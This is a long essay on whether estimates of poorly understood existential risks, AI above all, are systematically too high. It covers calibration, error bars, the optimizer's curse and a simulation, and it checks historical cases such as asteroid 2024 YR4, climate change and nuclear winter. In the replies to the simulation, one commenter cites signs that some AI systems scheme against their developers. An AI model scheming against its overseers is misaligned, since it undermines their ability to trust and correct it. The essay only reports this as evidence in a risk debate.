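Garfinkel argues that new and obscure risks can look worse than they are even to a perfectly reasonable person. When people first hear of a few dangers, he thinks they can sensibly give a credence (degree of belief) of about 10% to the claim that the danger is major, meaning that it will probably cause a catastrophe unless people prevent it. If so, there is about a 90% chance that understanding the danger much better would make it less worrying.

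Suppose there are ten such dangers, each with a credence of 10%, and researchers eventually learn the truth about all of them. On average, nine will turn out minor and their credences will fall to nearly 0%, while one will turn out major and its credence will rise to nearly 100%. The average will still be 10%. Nine of the ten estimates will look too high in hindsight, but no rule for lowering them in advance would have been right, because nobody knew which one would rise.

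This is a general property of calibrated estimates, those for which events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. A person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later, weighted by how likely each is. Here there is a 90% chance of a fall of 10 percentage points and a 10% chance of a rise of 90, so the estimate will probably fall, but the average change is zero. Garfinkel took part of his inspiration from Gregory Lewis's post on this point, "Rational Predictions Often Update Predictably".

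Now suppose researchers can get a clear answer about only five of the ten dangers. There is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that all five prove minor. If they do, the five unresolved dangers would rank highest, at 10% each, although they were never more likely to be major than the first five. Something like this may have happened with climate change and AI. Climate researchers can draw on tested models, records of past temperature changes and precise concepts such as sea level. Garfinkel wrote that for AI, people rely on abstract arguments, loose analogies and systems that may differ greatly from future ones. Ord himself called the case for AI risk the most speculative case for a major risk in his book.

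Garfinkel illustrates this with two slot machines. Each pays out either every time or never. The player cannot see the payouts and thinks each machine has a 90% chance of never paying. One machine has a model number, so the player can call the manufacturer, who will probably say that it never pays. If so, the player should prefer the other machine, which has no markings and still has a 10% chance of paying, while knowing that it is probably worthless too. Similarly, Garfinkel thinks people can reasonably worry more about AI than about better-understood risks while expecting that later observers will probably think they worried too much.

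One commenter pointed out that with enough machines, the player should eventually find one that is both easy to check and certain to pay. For example, if researchers could get clear answers about 50 dangers that each had a 10% chance of being major, the chance that all would prove minor would be only 0.5%. Garfinkel agreed that his argument depends on the list of risks being short, and suggested nuclear war, AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change and overpopulation. The same commenter also suggested that a well-understood major danger might be missing because society stops activities once they are clearly dangerous.

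A more serious objection is that the 10% starting estimate is too high. Another commenter could think of many things that might at first seem like "maybe this could be a huge threat", and expected about 99% of them to look implausible later. If the estimates for those fall to 1% and the rest rise to 100%, the average is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 2%, so a calibrated first estimate would also be about 2%. A reply noted that if one danger in ten proves real, the average is about 11%.

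Garfinkel conceded that 10% was somewhat arbitrary and meant it only for the most plausible dangers. He thought an initial credence below 1% was right in most cases, such as the idea that a collapse in honeybee numbers could end humanity. Overpopulation was a better candidate for 10%, because many serious people feared it in the 1960s and 1970s, and someone hearing of it then could not easily have known they were wrong. Deciding which dangers belong in the 10% group is also a judgement, and people who include a danger because others worry about it may only be repeating those people's estimates.

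### A biased prior and an untested one

Ed's 5% for Yellowstone and Garfinkel's 10% for a plausible new danger would both probably fall with study, but only Ed's is biased. If Ed gave 5% to each of twenty equally unlikely eruptions and his estimates were calibrated, we would expect one of them to happen. The scientific figure implies about a 1 in 700 chance that any of them would. With study, nearly all his estimates would fall, and almost none would rise to balance them. Garfinkel's 10% is reasonable if about one in ten dangers of that kind really is major.

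A fall in one estimate, or in a handful, therefore cannot show that the original estimates were biased. If ten independent dangers each had a calibrated 10% chance of being major, there would still be a 35% chance that all ten proved minor. With 30 such dangers, that chance would drop to about 4%, but far fewer than 30 well-studied dangers began at 10%. The observation selection effect also skews the record, because nobody would be left to record a danger that destroyed humanity.

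People can at least check their estimates for consistency. Someone who puts a risk at 10% but expects better evidence to lower that estimate to 2% on average should say 2% now. Someone who thinks the evidence has a 90% chance of lowering the estimate to almost nothing and a 10% chance of raising it to near certainty should stay at 10%.

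## How wide error bars raise the estimates of poorly understood risks

Someone who doesn't know whether a danger is negligible or serious has to combine both possibilities into one probability, and the serious one can dominate the result. The estimate for a danger that is probably tiny may therefore still be sizeable. Uncertainty also raises estimates when the argument for a low figure might be wrong, and when people compare many rough figures and notice the highest. It is reasonable to allow for serious possibilities and flawed arguments, but it is a mistake to take the highest of many rough figures at face value.

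### Averaging over the possibilities

Suppose a danger has a 90% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in a million this century and a 10% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 100. The overall probability of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,000. That is about a thousand times the more likely value of 1 in a million, but it isn't an overestimate. Among 1,000 dangers of this kind, about 100 would carry the higher risk, and we would expect about one catastrophe.

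A lognormal distribution spreads the possibilities more smoothly. It is bell-shaped on a scale where each step is a factor of ten, and it has a long upper tail. According to titotal, it tends to arise when someone multiplies several uncertain numbers whose errors are independent. If five such numbers are each typically wrong by a factor of 2.8, their product is typically wrong by a factor of ten.

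The distribution's long upper tail pulls its mean above its median. The mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the risk's natural logarithm. For a standard deviation of one factor of ten, σ is 2.303 and the multiplier is about 14. The table shows the results for dangers with a median risk of 1 in a million.

| Standard deviation, in factors of ten | Mean risk |
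|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 in 790,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 70,000 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 2 | 1 in 280 |

These figures count any probability above 100% as 100%. Without that cap, the bottom row would be 1 in 25, mostly because of impossible probabilities.

Two dangers with the same median can therefore have means almost 3,000 times apart simply because scientists understand one better than the other. If the distributions are right, neither mean is a mistake. The higher estimate will probably fall with further study, as in Garfinkel's argument. When the standard deviation is one factor of ten, the true risk has an 88% chance of being below the mean.

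The distributions are very hard to check because the mean depends heavily on the upper tail. With a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the true risk has only a 2.3% chance of being more than 100 times the median, but those values contribute 62% of the mean. Ruling them out would reduce the mean from 14 times the median to about 5.5 times.

A lognormal distribution can also raise the estimate of a risk for no good reason when the estimator is unsure how small the risk is. titotal compares existential risks with the population of Tanzania, which someone who has never looked it up can still place within about five orders of magnitude. It can't be 20 billion, and it is unlikely to be as small as a microstate's. Extinction risks have no such lower limit, so an estimator might be unsure whether a risk is 1 in a million or 1 in a trillion. That doubt should make almost no difference to the mean,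 but a lognormal distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so widening it to include very low values also adds very high ones.

Multiplying uncertain steps can also make an estimate too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each stage of the contest. Trump won the nomination. titotal suggests that Silver probably went wrong by ignoring the links between stages, since a candidate who survives one is more likely to survive the next. An estimate of AI risk that multiplies several steps could be too low for the same reason.

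Averaging over the uncertainty has little effect on Ord's figures if his own error bars are right. If his factor of three is one standard deviation, the mean is only 1.8 times the median. The effect could be much greater if the error bars should be wider, as Aird suspected, but only if Ord's figures are means, because figures closer to medians would not yet include it.

### The chance that an argument is flawed

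A scientific report may give a very low probability with narrow error bars and still rest on a faulty argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a report really gives the chance of catastrophe on the assumption that its argument is sound. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

where X means that the catastrophe happens, A that the argument is sound and ¬A that it is flawed. The vertical bar means "given that".

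Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. If its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the possibility of a flaw adds 1 in a million to the overall probability. The overall probability is then about a thousand times the report's figure, and it cannot fall below 1 in a million however small that figure is.

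A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, give the wrong drug dose about 1–2% of the time. Some errors come from gaps in scientific knowledge rather than carelessness. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was warming it.

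One analysis of the RHIC collider put the risk from strange matter below 1 in 500 million per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in its argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, over a million times the calculated risk.

Independent safety arguments reduce the lowest risk estimate that can be justified, because all of them would have to fail before the danger could be real. A 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons not to fear black holes. They should evaporate almost at once. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If that reasoning also failed, the survival of dense stars would still show that black holes could not consume the Earth quickly.

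A possible flaw in a safety argument raises the risk estimate more for a new technology than for a natural hazard, because humanity's long survival is separate evidence that natural risks are low. Ord put the risk from stellar explosions at 1 in a billion. Even if the astronomy behind that figure is wrong, the survival record suggests that all natural risks together are probably below 1 in 870 per century. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the astronomy therefore adds at most about 1 in 870,000 to the estimate. A new technology has no such record. If the argument that it is safe also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a 10% risk, the possible flaw would add 1 in 10,000.

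This correction still cannot explain the highest figures in Ord's table. Ord and colleagues noted that it matters only when the original estimate is very low, and that it might change a 10% risk to only 10.001%. It also lowers very high estimates. If an argument implies a 90% risk but has an even chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is flawed, the overall probability is about 46%. The correction would mostly raise the lowest estimates in Ord's table, which would narrow the gap between asteroids and AI.

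Some people objected that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel. They also applied the formula to their own paper, and concluded that even a reader who gives their method only a 10% chance of being right should raise the 1 in a billion figure to about 1 in 10 million.

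### The optimizer's curse

When people rank many uncertain estimates, the top one is likely to have a large upward error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In the paper's simplest example, three options have equal true values, and each estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 above the true value.

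The curse is strong only when the errors are large compared with the differences between the true values. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, the overestimate is 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. In the second case, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 98% of the time.

When estimates are uncertain by factors of ten, the highest of them can be far too high. Suppose several dangers are equally probable and each estimate has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100). The highest of three estimates will typically be about 50 times too high. With ten estimates, the highest will be about 1,200 times too high, and with 100 it will be about 100,000 times too high.

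*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, emphasises that the option with the highest estimated value may still be the best choice, even though that estimate is too high. If all the errors are equally large, the danger with the highest estimate is still the best guess for the greatest danger.

The curse can explain why the newest risks rank highest only if estimates for new dangers have larger errors than those for old ones, which seems likely. If the errors were equal, chance could just as easily inflate the estimate for an old danger. But symmetrical errors would also push some new dangers to the bottom of the list, and the bottom of Ord's table consists of natural risks that scientists understand fairly well. Perhaps new dangers are missing there because people drop a speculative danger from the list once their first estimate comes out low. If not, something besides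 random error must be raising the figures for new technologies.

### Correcting an estimate by shrinkage

Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian correction that they called "disciplined skepticism". It pulls each estimate towards a prior, and pulls noisier estimates further. On a scale of powers of ten, −5 means 1 in 100,000 and −1 means 1 in 10. If the prior and the errors are both bell-shaped on that scale, the corrected estimate is

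prior + (estimate − prior) × s²/(s² + e²)

where s is the spread of true risks around the prior and e is the error of the estimate, both in factors of ten.

Suppose a risk has a prior log10 probability of −5 with a spread of 1, and an estimate of −1 with an error of 2. The estimate is 4 above the prior, and the correction keeps 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, of that gap. The corrected estimate is therefore −5 + 0.8 = −4.2, about 1 in 16,000. If the error is only 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.8 and the corrected estimate is −1.8, about 1 in 63.

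The corrected estimate is a median. As before shrinkage, the overall probability of catastrophe is the mean, which is higher than the median because some uncertainty remains.

| Spread of true risks | Error of the estimate | Corrected estimate | Corrected median | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.8 | 1 in 63 | 1 in 37 |
| 1 | 2 | −4.2 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1.2 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 9 |
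| 2 | 2 | −3.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 23 |

In the bottom row, shrinkage lowers the median from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, but the mean is still more than 4%. A noisy estimate becomes negligible only if the prior gives very little weight to high risks. People who agree about how noisy the estimates for AI are can therefore still disagree about whether AI is a serious danger.

Shrinkage can also change the ranking. Ord puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and the risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000, or −1 and −3 in base-10 logarithms. Suppose the errors in these logarithms are 2 and 0.5, and the prior is centered on −5. If the prior has a spread of 1, the corrected mean is about 1 in 1,500 for nuclear war, slightly higher than the 1 in 1,900 for AI. If the spread is 2, AI ranks higher again, with a corrected mean about 30 times that of nuclear war.

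The published estimates can't show which spread is right. The eleven figures in Ord's table have a standard deviation of about 2.3 factors of ten. That variation could come mainly from real differences between the risks or mainly from errors in the estimates, although the good evidence that natural risks are low suggests that at least some of the differences are real. Jim Buhler, commenting on a post by titotal, noted that global health charities have a natural prior because researchers have measured many similar programmes. He saw no equivalent prior for comparing those programmes with efforts to prevent extinction.

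### titotal's simulation

*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) tries to estimate how large the curse might be for existential risks, using a computer simulation. An imaginary researcher estimates the probability that each of 100 dangers causes human extinction, then picks the highest estimate. The simulation repeats this several thousand times and compares the top estimate with the true risk.

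In titotal's model, the true risks start at 1 in 10 million and follow a power law with an exponent of 2, so a tenth as many risks exceed 1% as exceed 0.1%. titotal chose a power law because the sizes of earthquakes, floods, wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow one, and took the exponent from the usual range of 2 to 3. Each estimate is the true risk multiplied by a random lognormal error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about 68% of the estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. titotal based that standard deviation on the wide disagreement in surveys of experts. The model caps estimates at 100%.

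The researcher overestimated the top danger by a median factor of about 60,000. Typically, the researcher thought it had a 1% chance of destroying humanity when the true chance was closer to 1 in a million. In one run, the estimate was 6.64% and the true chance was 0.00002%.

With ten dangers instead of 100, the median overestimate fell to about 1,000 times, and with 1,000 dangers it rose to about a million times. Reducing the error by one factor of ten reduced the overestimate roughly a hundredfold. Even when the researcher underestimated each danger by a factor of 1,000 on average, the top estimate was still about ten times too high. The overestimate disappeared only when titotal combined several favourable settings, such as fewer dangers, smaller errors and a much wider spread of true risks.

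The choice of 100 dangers is debatable, since published lists are much shorter. titotal argues that dangers people dismissed after a rough calculation or a conversation should count too, because a different error could have put them on the list. That seems right for dangers people seriously considered, but nobody knows how many there were.

#### Grounded and speculative dangers

Another version bears more directly on the pattern in Ord's table. titotal divided the 100 dangers into 50 "grounded" ones, with errors of one order of magnitude, and 50 "speculative" ones, with errors of two orders of magnitude. Both groups' true risks came from the same distribution. In the median case, the top speculative danger looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but was really about a quarter as dangerous.

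The reversal happens because the top-ranked grounded danger tends to be one of the worse ones, whereas choosing the top-ranked speculative danger is close to choosing at random.

Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, a smaller gap than the false one in the simulation. titotal concluded that someone who accepted Ord's estimates but thought the AI figure much more uncertain could reasonably consider nuclear war the greater risk. The simulation shows that differences in error alone could produce a gap as large as Ord's, but not that they did, because it assumes that speculative dangers are no worse than grounded ones. That assumption is false if the growth explanation is correct.

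### Replies to the simulation

One commenter objected that the true risks in the model were too close together and the errors too wide. Most of the true risks lay between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, and the commenter thought the worst and mildest real dangers must differ by far more than a factor of 100. titotal then widened the spread of true risks by lowering the exponent to 1.5, and reduced the errors to 1.5 orders of magnitude. The median overestimate fell to a factor of just over 100, which is still large but hundreds of times smaller than the original result.

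The objection is serious. In the original model, the true risks have a standard deviation of only 0.43 factors of ten, compared with 2 for the errors. There is also only a 1 in 10,000 chance that at least one of the 100 dangers has a true risk of 1 in 10 or more, so a researcher in the model's world should distrust any estimate that high. titotal chose the overall level of risk to make the top estimates resemble published ones, and with errors this large, much higher true risks would have pushed many estimates to 100%. But if the errors are smaller, the same published figures are compatible with much higher true risks. titotal acknowledged that the power law was the weakest part of the model, because the natural examples involve large and small events of one kind rather than different kinds of danger.

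The model also treats errors as independent, but an estimator who is too gloomy about human cooperation may overestimate every danger by a similar factor. This shared error doesn't affect the ranking, so the curse comes only from the errors that differ between dangers. If 100 equally probable dangers had errors of around a factor of 100, with a correlation of 0.5, the typical overestimate from selection would fall from a factor of about 100,000 to about 3,500. titotal expected correlations to make the curse smaller overall, although shared gloom would still make every estimate too high.

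Several lists rank AI first, although different groups should choose different dangers if the top place were mostly luck. titotal answered that early writers on existential risk may have overestimated AI by chance and passed the error on through a close-knit community. Another commenter countered that several people had identified the danger from AI independently, often before anyone ranked or quantified it, and that the arguments had convinced experts from very different backgrounds.

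The agreement is better evidence for AI's rank than for its probability. Independent errors, however large, would put AI near the bottom of some lists as well as at the top of others. But people can independently recognise a danger and still disagree about its size, and the estimates from Ord and the superforecasters differ by a factor of 26. Even estimates of the risk from AI alone are subject to some selection. titotal pointed out that interviewers ask about AI rather than supervolcanoes because earlier rankings put AI near the top.

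The second commenter also cited later evidence, including AI's cyberattack abilities and signs that some AI systems scheme against their developers. Evidence that arrives after people have singled out a danger is especially valuable because the original selection did not depend on it. With a prior of −5, a spread of 1 and a first estimate of −1 with an error of 2, the corrected median was 1 in 16,000. A second, independent estimate of −1 with an error of 1 would raise it to about 1 in 600. However, the evidence cited concerns particular steps towards a catastrophe and doesn't directly measure how often those steps would end in extinction, so its effect on the overall error is hard to judge.

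Another objection is that it seems absurd to cut an estimate by several factors of ten without learning anything new about the danger. titotal replied that the danger's place at the top of the ranking is itself information. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often whoever most overestimated the item's value, so careful bidders offer less than their own estimates. The charity evaluator GiveWell made this kind of correction when it cut its estimate of the benefits of deworming programmes by a factor of about 8, because the estimate relied so heavily on a single trial. titotal found no comparable correction in published estimates of existential risk, though some estimators may have lowered their figures informally.

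### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The estimated probability of an asteroid impact recently rose because of wide error bars, then fell sharply. On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that was due to pass close to the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was large enough to devastate a local area, but not to threaten humanity. In *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA, Borzych (2025) puts the first estimate of the chance of impact at about 0.05%.

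The estimate passed 1% in late January and reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an asteroid of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), and soon reached 0.004%. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fall to observations in the second half of February, mostly with some of the largest ground-based telescopes.

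ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and fall as a well-understood pattern. In a simplified version, the asteroid could be anywhere along a line 26 million kilometres long, with every position equally likely. The Earth, about 13,000 kilometres across, covers 0.05% of the line, so the chance of impact is 0.05%. If better observations shorten the line to 430,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%, even though the asteroid's path hasn't changed. When the line shrinks again and no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost zero.

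In 2025, astronomers also estimated a 4% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the numbers behind the fall in that estimate. On the axis used in the paper, the asteroid had to pass through a strip about 2,600 kilometres wide to hit the Moon. The 2025 prediction was centred about 10,000 kilometres from the middle of the strip, with a standard deviation of 23,000 kilometres. A bell curve with those values has about 4% of its area inside the strip.

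In February 2026, observations by the James Webb Space Telescope reduced the standard deviation to 720 kilometres. The new prediction was about 28 standard deviations from the strip's nearest edge, which ruled out an impact. Even with the right centre, the earlier prediction would still have put the chance of impact at about 3% because its error bars were so wide.

None of this shows that the estimates were biased. On 4 February 2025, two weeks before the peak, Farnocchia (2025) told other asteroid specialists in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* that the chance of an Earth impact would probably drop below 0.1%, but might rise above 20%. A correct 3% estimate should eventually fall to zero about 97 times in 100. The estimated chance of impact for Apophis, a larger asteroid, also peaked at 2.7% in 2004 before astronomers ruled out that impact. Even if both peak estimates were correct, there was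 a 94% chance that neither asteroid would hit the Earth on the dates in question.

The public heard about 2024 YR4 because its estimate was unusually high, so it was also a selected case. But selecting the highest estimate causes no bias if every estimate has already been correctly adjusted for error. Astronomers can test this over time. Farnocchia noted that an asteroid of this size hits the Earth about once every 5,000 years, which would mean a 1% alert about once every 50 years. If such alerts kept coming every few years, the probabilities would be too high. Nobody can run the same test on estimates of AI risk, because there is no known rate of AI catastrophes to compare them with.

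## How estimates of older risks changed as knowledge grew

The estimation explanation holds that people overestimate dangers they understand poorly. If so, estimates for older dangers should have started high and fallen as research progressed. Some have fallen, but others rose or hardly changed. A fall supports the explanation only if it came from better knowledge, because if the danger itself has shrunk, the first estimate may have been right.

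### Climate change

Both kinds of fall happened with climate change. In his 2024 reassessment, Ord divided the problem into how much carbon people emit, how much warming that carbon causes, and how much damage the warming does.

Humanity lowered the risk on the first step. Climate scientists had used four standard pathways for greenhouse gases, and many of the direst predictions assumed the worst, RCP 8.5. By 2024 the world was clearly heading for somewhere between the two lowest pathways. Ord gave some of the credit to humanity's response to the threat.

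The second step depends on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial level. With no feedbacks, doubling would cause about 1.2°C of warming. Feedbacks from water vapour and clouds raise that figure and make it much harder to estimate. The usual range of 1.5–4.5°C dates from 1979 and barely changed in the next 40 years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave only a two-thirds chance that the true value lay in that range. That left about a 1 in 6 chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C, where Ord thought much of the existential risk lay.

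In its latest assessment, the IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C and gave a 95% chance that the sensitivity is below 5°C. Interpolating between those figures puts the chance of exceeding 4.5°C at roughly 1 in 10. Ord called this change evidential rather than causal, because the climate itself had not become any less sensitive. (Scientists had also learned that very mild warming was less likely than they had hoped.)

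Some fears about extreme warming have also faded. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that, according to a paper in *Nature*, no amount of carbon dioxide could make the oceans evaporate completely, as may have happened on Venus. Scientists were less sure whether carbon dioxide could cause a "moist greenhouse" effect, which might add about 40°C of warming.

The third step moved the other way. A commenter on Ord's reassessment pointed out that the IPCC's 2022 report expected serious harm at lower temperatures than its 2014 report had, by about a degree for some global risks. If 3°C of warming is now expected to do the damage once expected at 4°C, then lowering the warming forecast from 4°C to 3°C leaves the expected damage unchanged. The commenter still thought the fall in likely warming mattered more, and found it a little suspicious that all the impact estimates had moved in the same direction,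 since governments approve the summary they appear in. But Ord accepted that this looked like a serious negative update, and wrote that "mixed" might describe climate risk better than the "down" he had given in his talk.

### Large asteroids

The estimated risk from large asteroids has fallen more than almost any other, almost entirely because knowledge improved. In 1994, when researchers had only recently begun to take impacts seriously, the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that an object about 2 kilometres across would hit the Earth in the next century. They expected such an impact to kill a large fraction of humanity. Two years earlier, a NASA panel had estimated that about 2,000 asteroids more than a kilometre across came near the Earth's orbit, but astronomers had found only a small share of them.

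In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than 1 kilometre across within ten years. By 2011 its scientists had concluded that there were only about 980, of which astronomers had found 911. In his 2020 book, Ord puts the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth in an average century at about 1 in 6,000. Astronomers had found about 95% of these asteroids, and none was on course to hit within a hundred years. The remaining risk came from the undiscovered 5%, which reduced the chance for the next century to 0.05 × 1/6,000, or 1 in 120,000. For asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, the chance fell from 1 in 1.5 million to below 1 in 150 million.

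The surveys showed astronomers that an asteroid big enough to cause human extinction is very unlikely to hit the Earth this century. They did not make the Earth any safer. The average rate of impacts stayed the same, and Wiblin and colleagues note that no known method of deflection would work on an asteroid that large.

This twentyfold fall does not mean the earlier estimate was too high. Someone who knew only the average rate would have been right to say 1 in 6,000. They could also have predicted that a survey of 95% of the asteroids would have about a 1 in 6,300 chance of finding one on a collision course, and would otherwise reduce the risk about twentyfold. The estimate was unbiased even though it was very likely to fall. The early estimates for the much smaller asteroid 2024 YR4 may also have been unbiased.

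### Supervolcanoes

Estimates of how often supervolcanoes erupt have risen. The largest eruptions throw out at least a trillion tonnes of material. In 2004 a team led by the geologist Ben Mason estimated that they happen once every 45,000 to 714,000 years on average. In 2018 Jonathan Rougier and colleagues revised this to once every 17,000 years or so, with a 95% confidence range of 5,200 to 48,000 years. Rougier's team allowed for the fact that older eruptions are more likely to be missing from the geological record. The estimated chance of such an eruption in a given century rose from between 1 in 7,100 and 1 in 450 to about 1 in 170.

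This revision probably changes the estimated risk of extinction much less than the estimated frequency of eruptions. If supervolcanoes erupt every 17,000 years on average, humanity has lived through about twelve eruptions in its 200,000 years, compared with zero to four under the older figures. Since humanity has survived, the more often supervolcanoes erupt, the less deadly a typical eruption must be.

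Research on the eruption of Toba in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, supports the same conclusion. In the 1990s some scientists suggested that Toba had cooled the world so much that only a few thousand people survived. But sediment from Lake Malawi, studied in 2013, showed no sign of severe cooling in East Africa at the time, and in 2018 archaeologists reported that people at a site on the South African coast had thrived throughout. Supervolcanic eruptions now look more frequent but easier to survive. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from them, 1 in 10,000, is still a hundred times his estimate for asteroids and comets, partly because scientists cannot check every volcano and rule out an eruption this century.

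### Nuclear war before nuclear winter

People feared that nuclear war would end humanity decades before anyone had calculated that it might cause a nuclear winter. The first fear was that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. After World War II, people came to fear radioactive fallout instead, which wipes out humanity in Nevil Shute's 1957 novel *On the Beach*. By the 1970s, scientists were also studying how nuclear war could damage the ozone layer.

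According to an article in Physics Today, some studies in the mid-1960s loosely mentioned that smoke from burning targets might affect the climate, but nobody calculated the size of the effect until 1982. That year, the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much sunlight would be lost if a war set fire to a million square kilometres of forest.

Fear of nuclear extinction therefore persisted while the suspected cause changed several times. People may have decided the danger was extreme and then kept finding new reasons to think so. But the early worriers were right that a nuclear war could have global effects beyond the blasts, though they were wrong about which effects.

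### Nuclear winter

Estimates for nuclear winter began with *Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon, Ackerman and colleagues, 1983). It found that a war using several thousand megatons (a megaton equals the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT) could reduce daylight to a few percent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. In a typical case, temperatures fell by about 35°C. Even 100 megatons exploded over large cities might cause months of frost. In a companion paper, a group led by the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that they could not exclude human extinction.

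The simple 1983 model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air above a surface that stored no heat, so it left out the moderating effect of the oceans. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, count eleven comprehensive studies over the next eight years, many of which found milder effects. Two climate scientists whose 1986 results were less severe used the term "nuclear autumn". Studies with better models in the early 1990s, including a 1990 reappraisal by Turco's group, still predicted dramatic cooling, but of 10–20°C on land instead of 35°C.

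Research then almost stopped until 2007, and the next results were in some ways worse. *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) simulated the ten years after a war that put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the air. It was the first such study to combine a model of the atmosphere with a full model of the ocean. The global average temperature fell by 7–8°C for several years and was still 4°C below normal after a decade. For comparison, the world was about 5°C colder than now at the depth of the last ice age. Rain and snow decreased by 45%, and in Iowa the daily minimum temperature stayed below freezing for more than a year.

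The effects lasted longer because the model's atmosphere extended to an altitude of 80 kilometres. Sunlight heated the smoke, and it rose far above the rain that would have washed it out. The amount of smoke took 4.6 years to drop to about a third of its original level. Older models had either fixed the height of the smoke or stopped too low for it to rise so far. Robock and colleagues' predictions were more severe than the earlier ones, even though the world's arsenals had shrunk by a factor of three since the 1980s. Critics had expected the predictions to become milder as scientists dealt with the uncertainties.

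Other studies from 2007 predicted that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would cause 1.25°C of global cooling for several years and 10% less rain, even though the bombs' combined yield would be only 1.5 megatons.

In 2018 scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, studied the same kind of regional war and found no nuclear winter. An earlier team had predicted a peak cooling of 1.6°C using the same scenario and climate model. Scouras and colleagues trace the disagreement to how high the smoke would rise, which depends on how much there is to burn in the cities and whether the fires merge into a firestorm. In 2020 a second weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, got a result between the two, with more cooling than Los Alamos had found but for less time than the earlier team had predicted.

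The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by Congress, did no modelling of its own. It found that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, which no longer exist, and that countries would probably use about half of their weapons. The largest of its four scenarios has 2,000 warheads. It also found that uncertainty builds up at each step from the explosions to the food supply, and concluded that nobody can yet give precise outcomes for any particular war.

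Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists largely agree that the planet would cool if a lot of smoke reached the upper atmosphere, but disagree about whether it would get there. Ross points out that university scientists tend to predict severe effects while weapons laboratory scientists tend to doubt them, and argues that the laboratories have an interest in the outcome. The United Nations expects to publish its own study in 2027.

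More than 40 years of research have therefore moved the estimates both down and up without settling them, and nobody has converted the results into an agreed probability of extinction. The published figures show no trend: 1% in the 2008 Oxford survey, 0.005% in Pamlin and Armstrong's list, and 0.074% among the superforecasters of 2022.

### Overpopulation

In his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The world's population was then about 3.5 billion and growing by about 2.1% a year. At that rate it would have reached about 54 billion by 2100.

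Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people, far fewer than predicted. New varieties of wheat and rice greatly increased harvests in Asia, and birth rates fell in most of the world. Population growth is now below 1% a year. In 2024 the United Nations projected that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline slowly.

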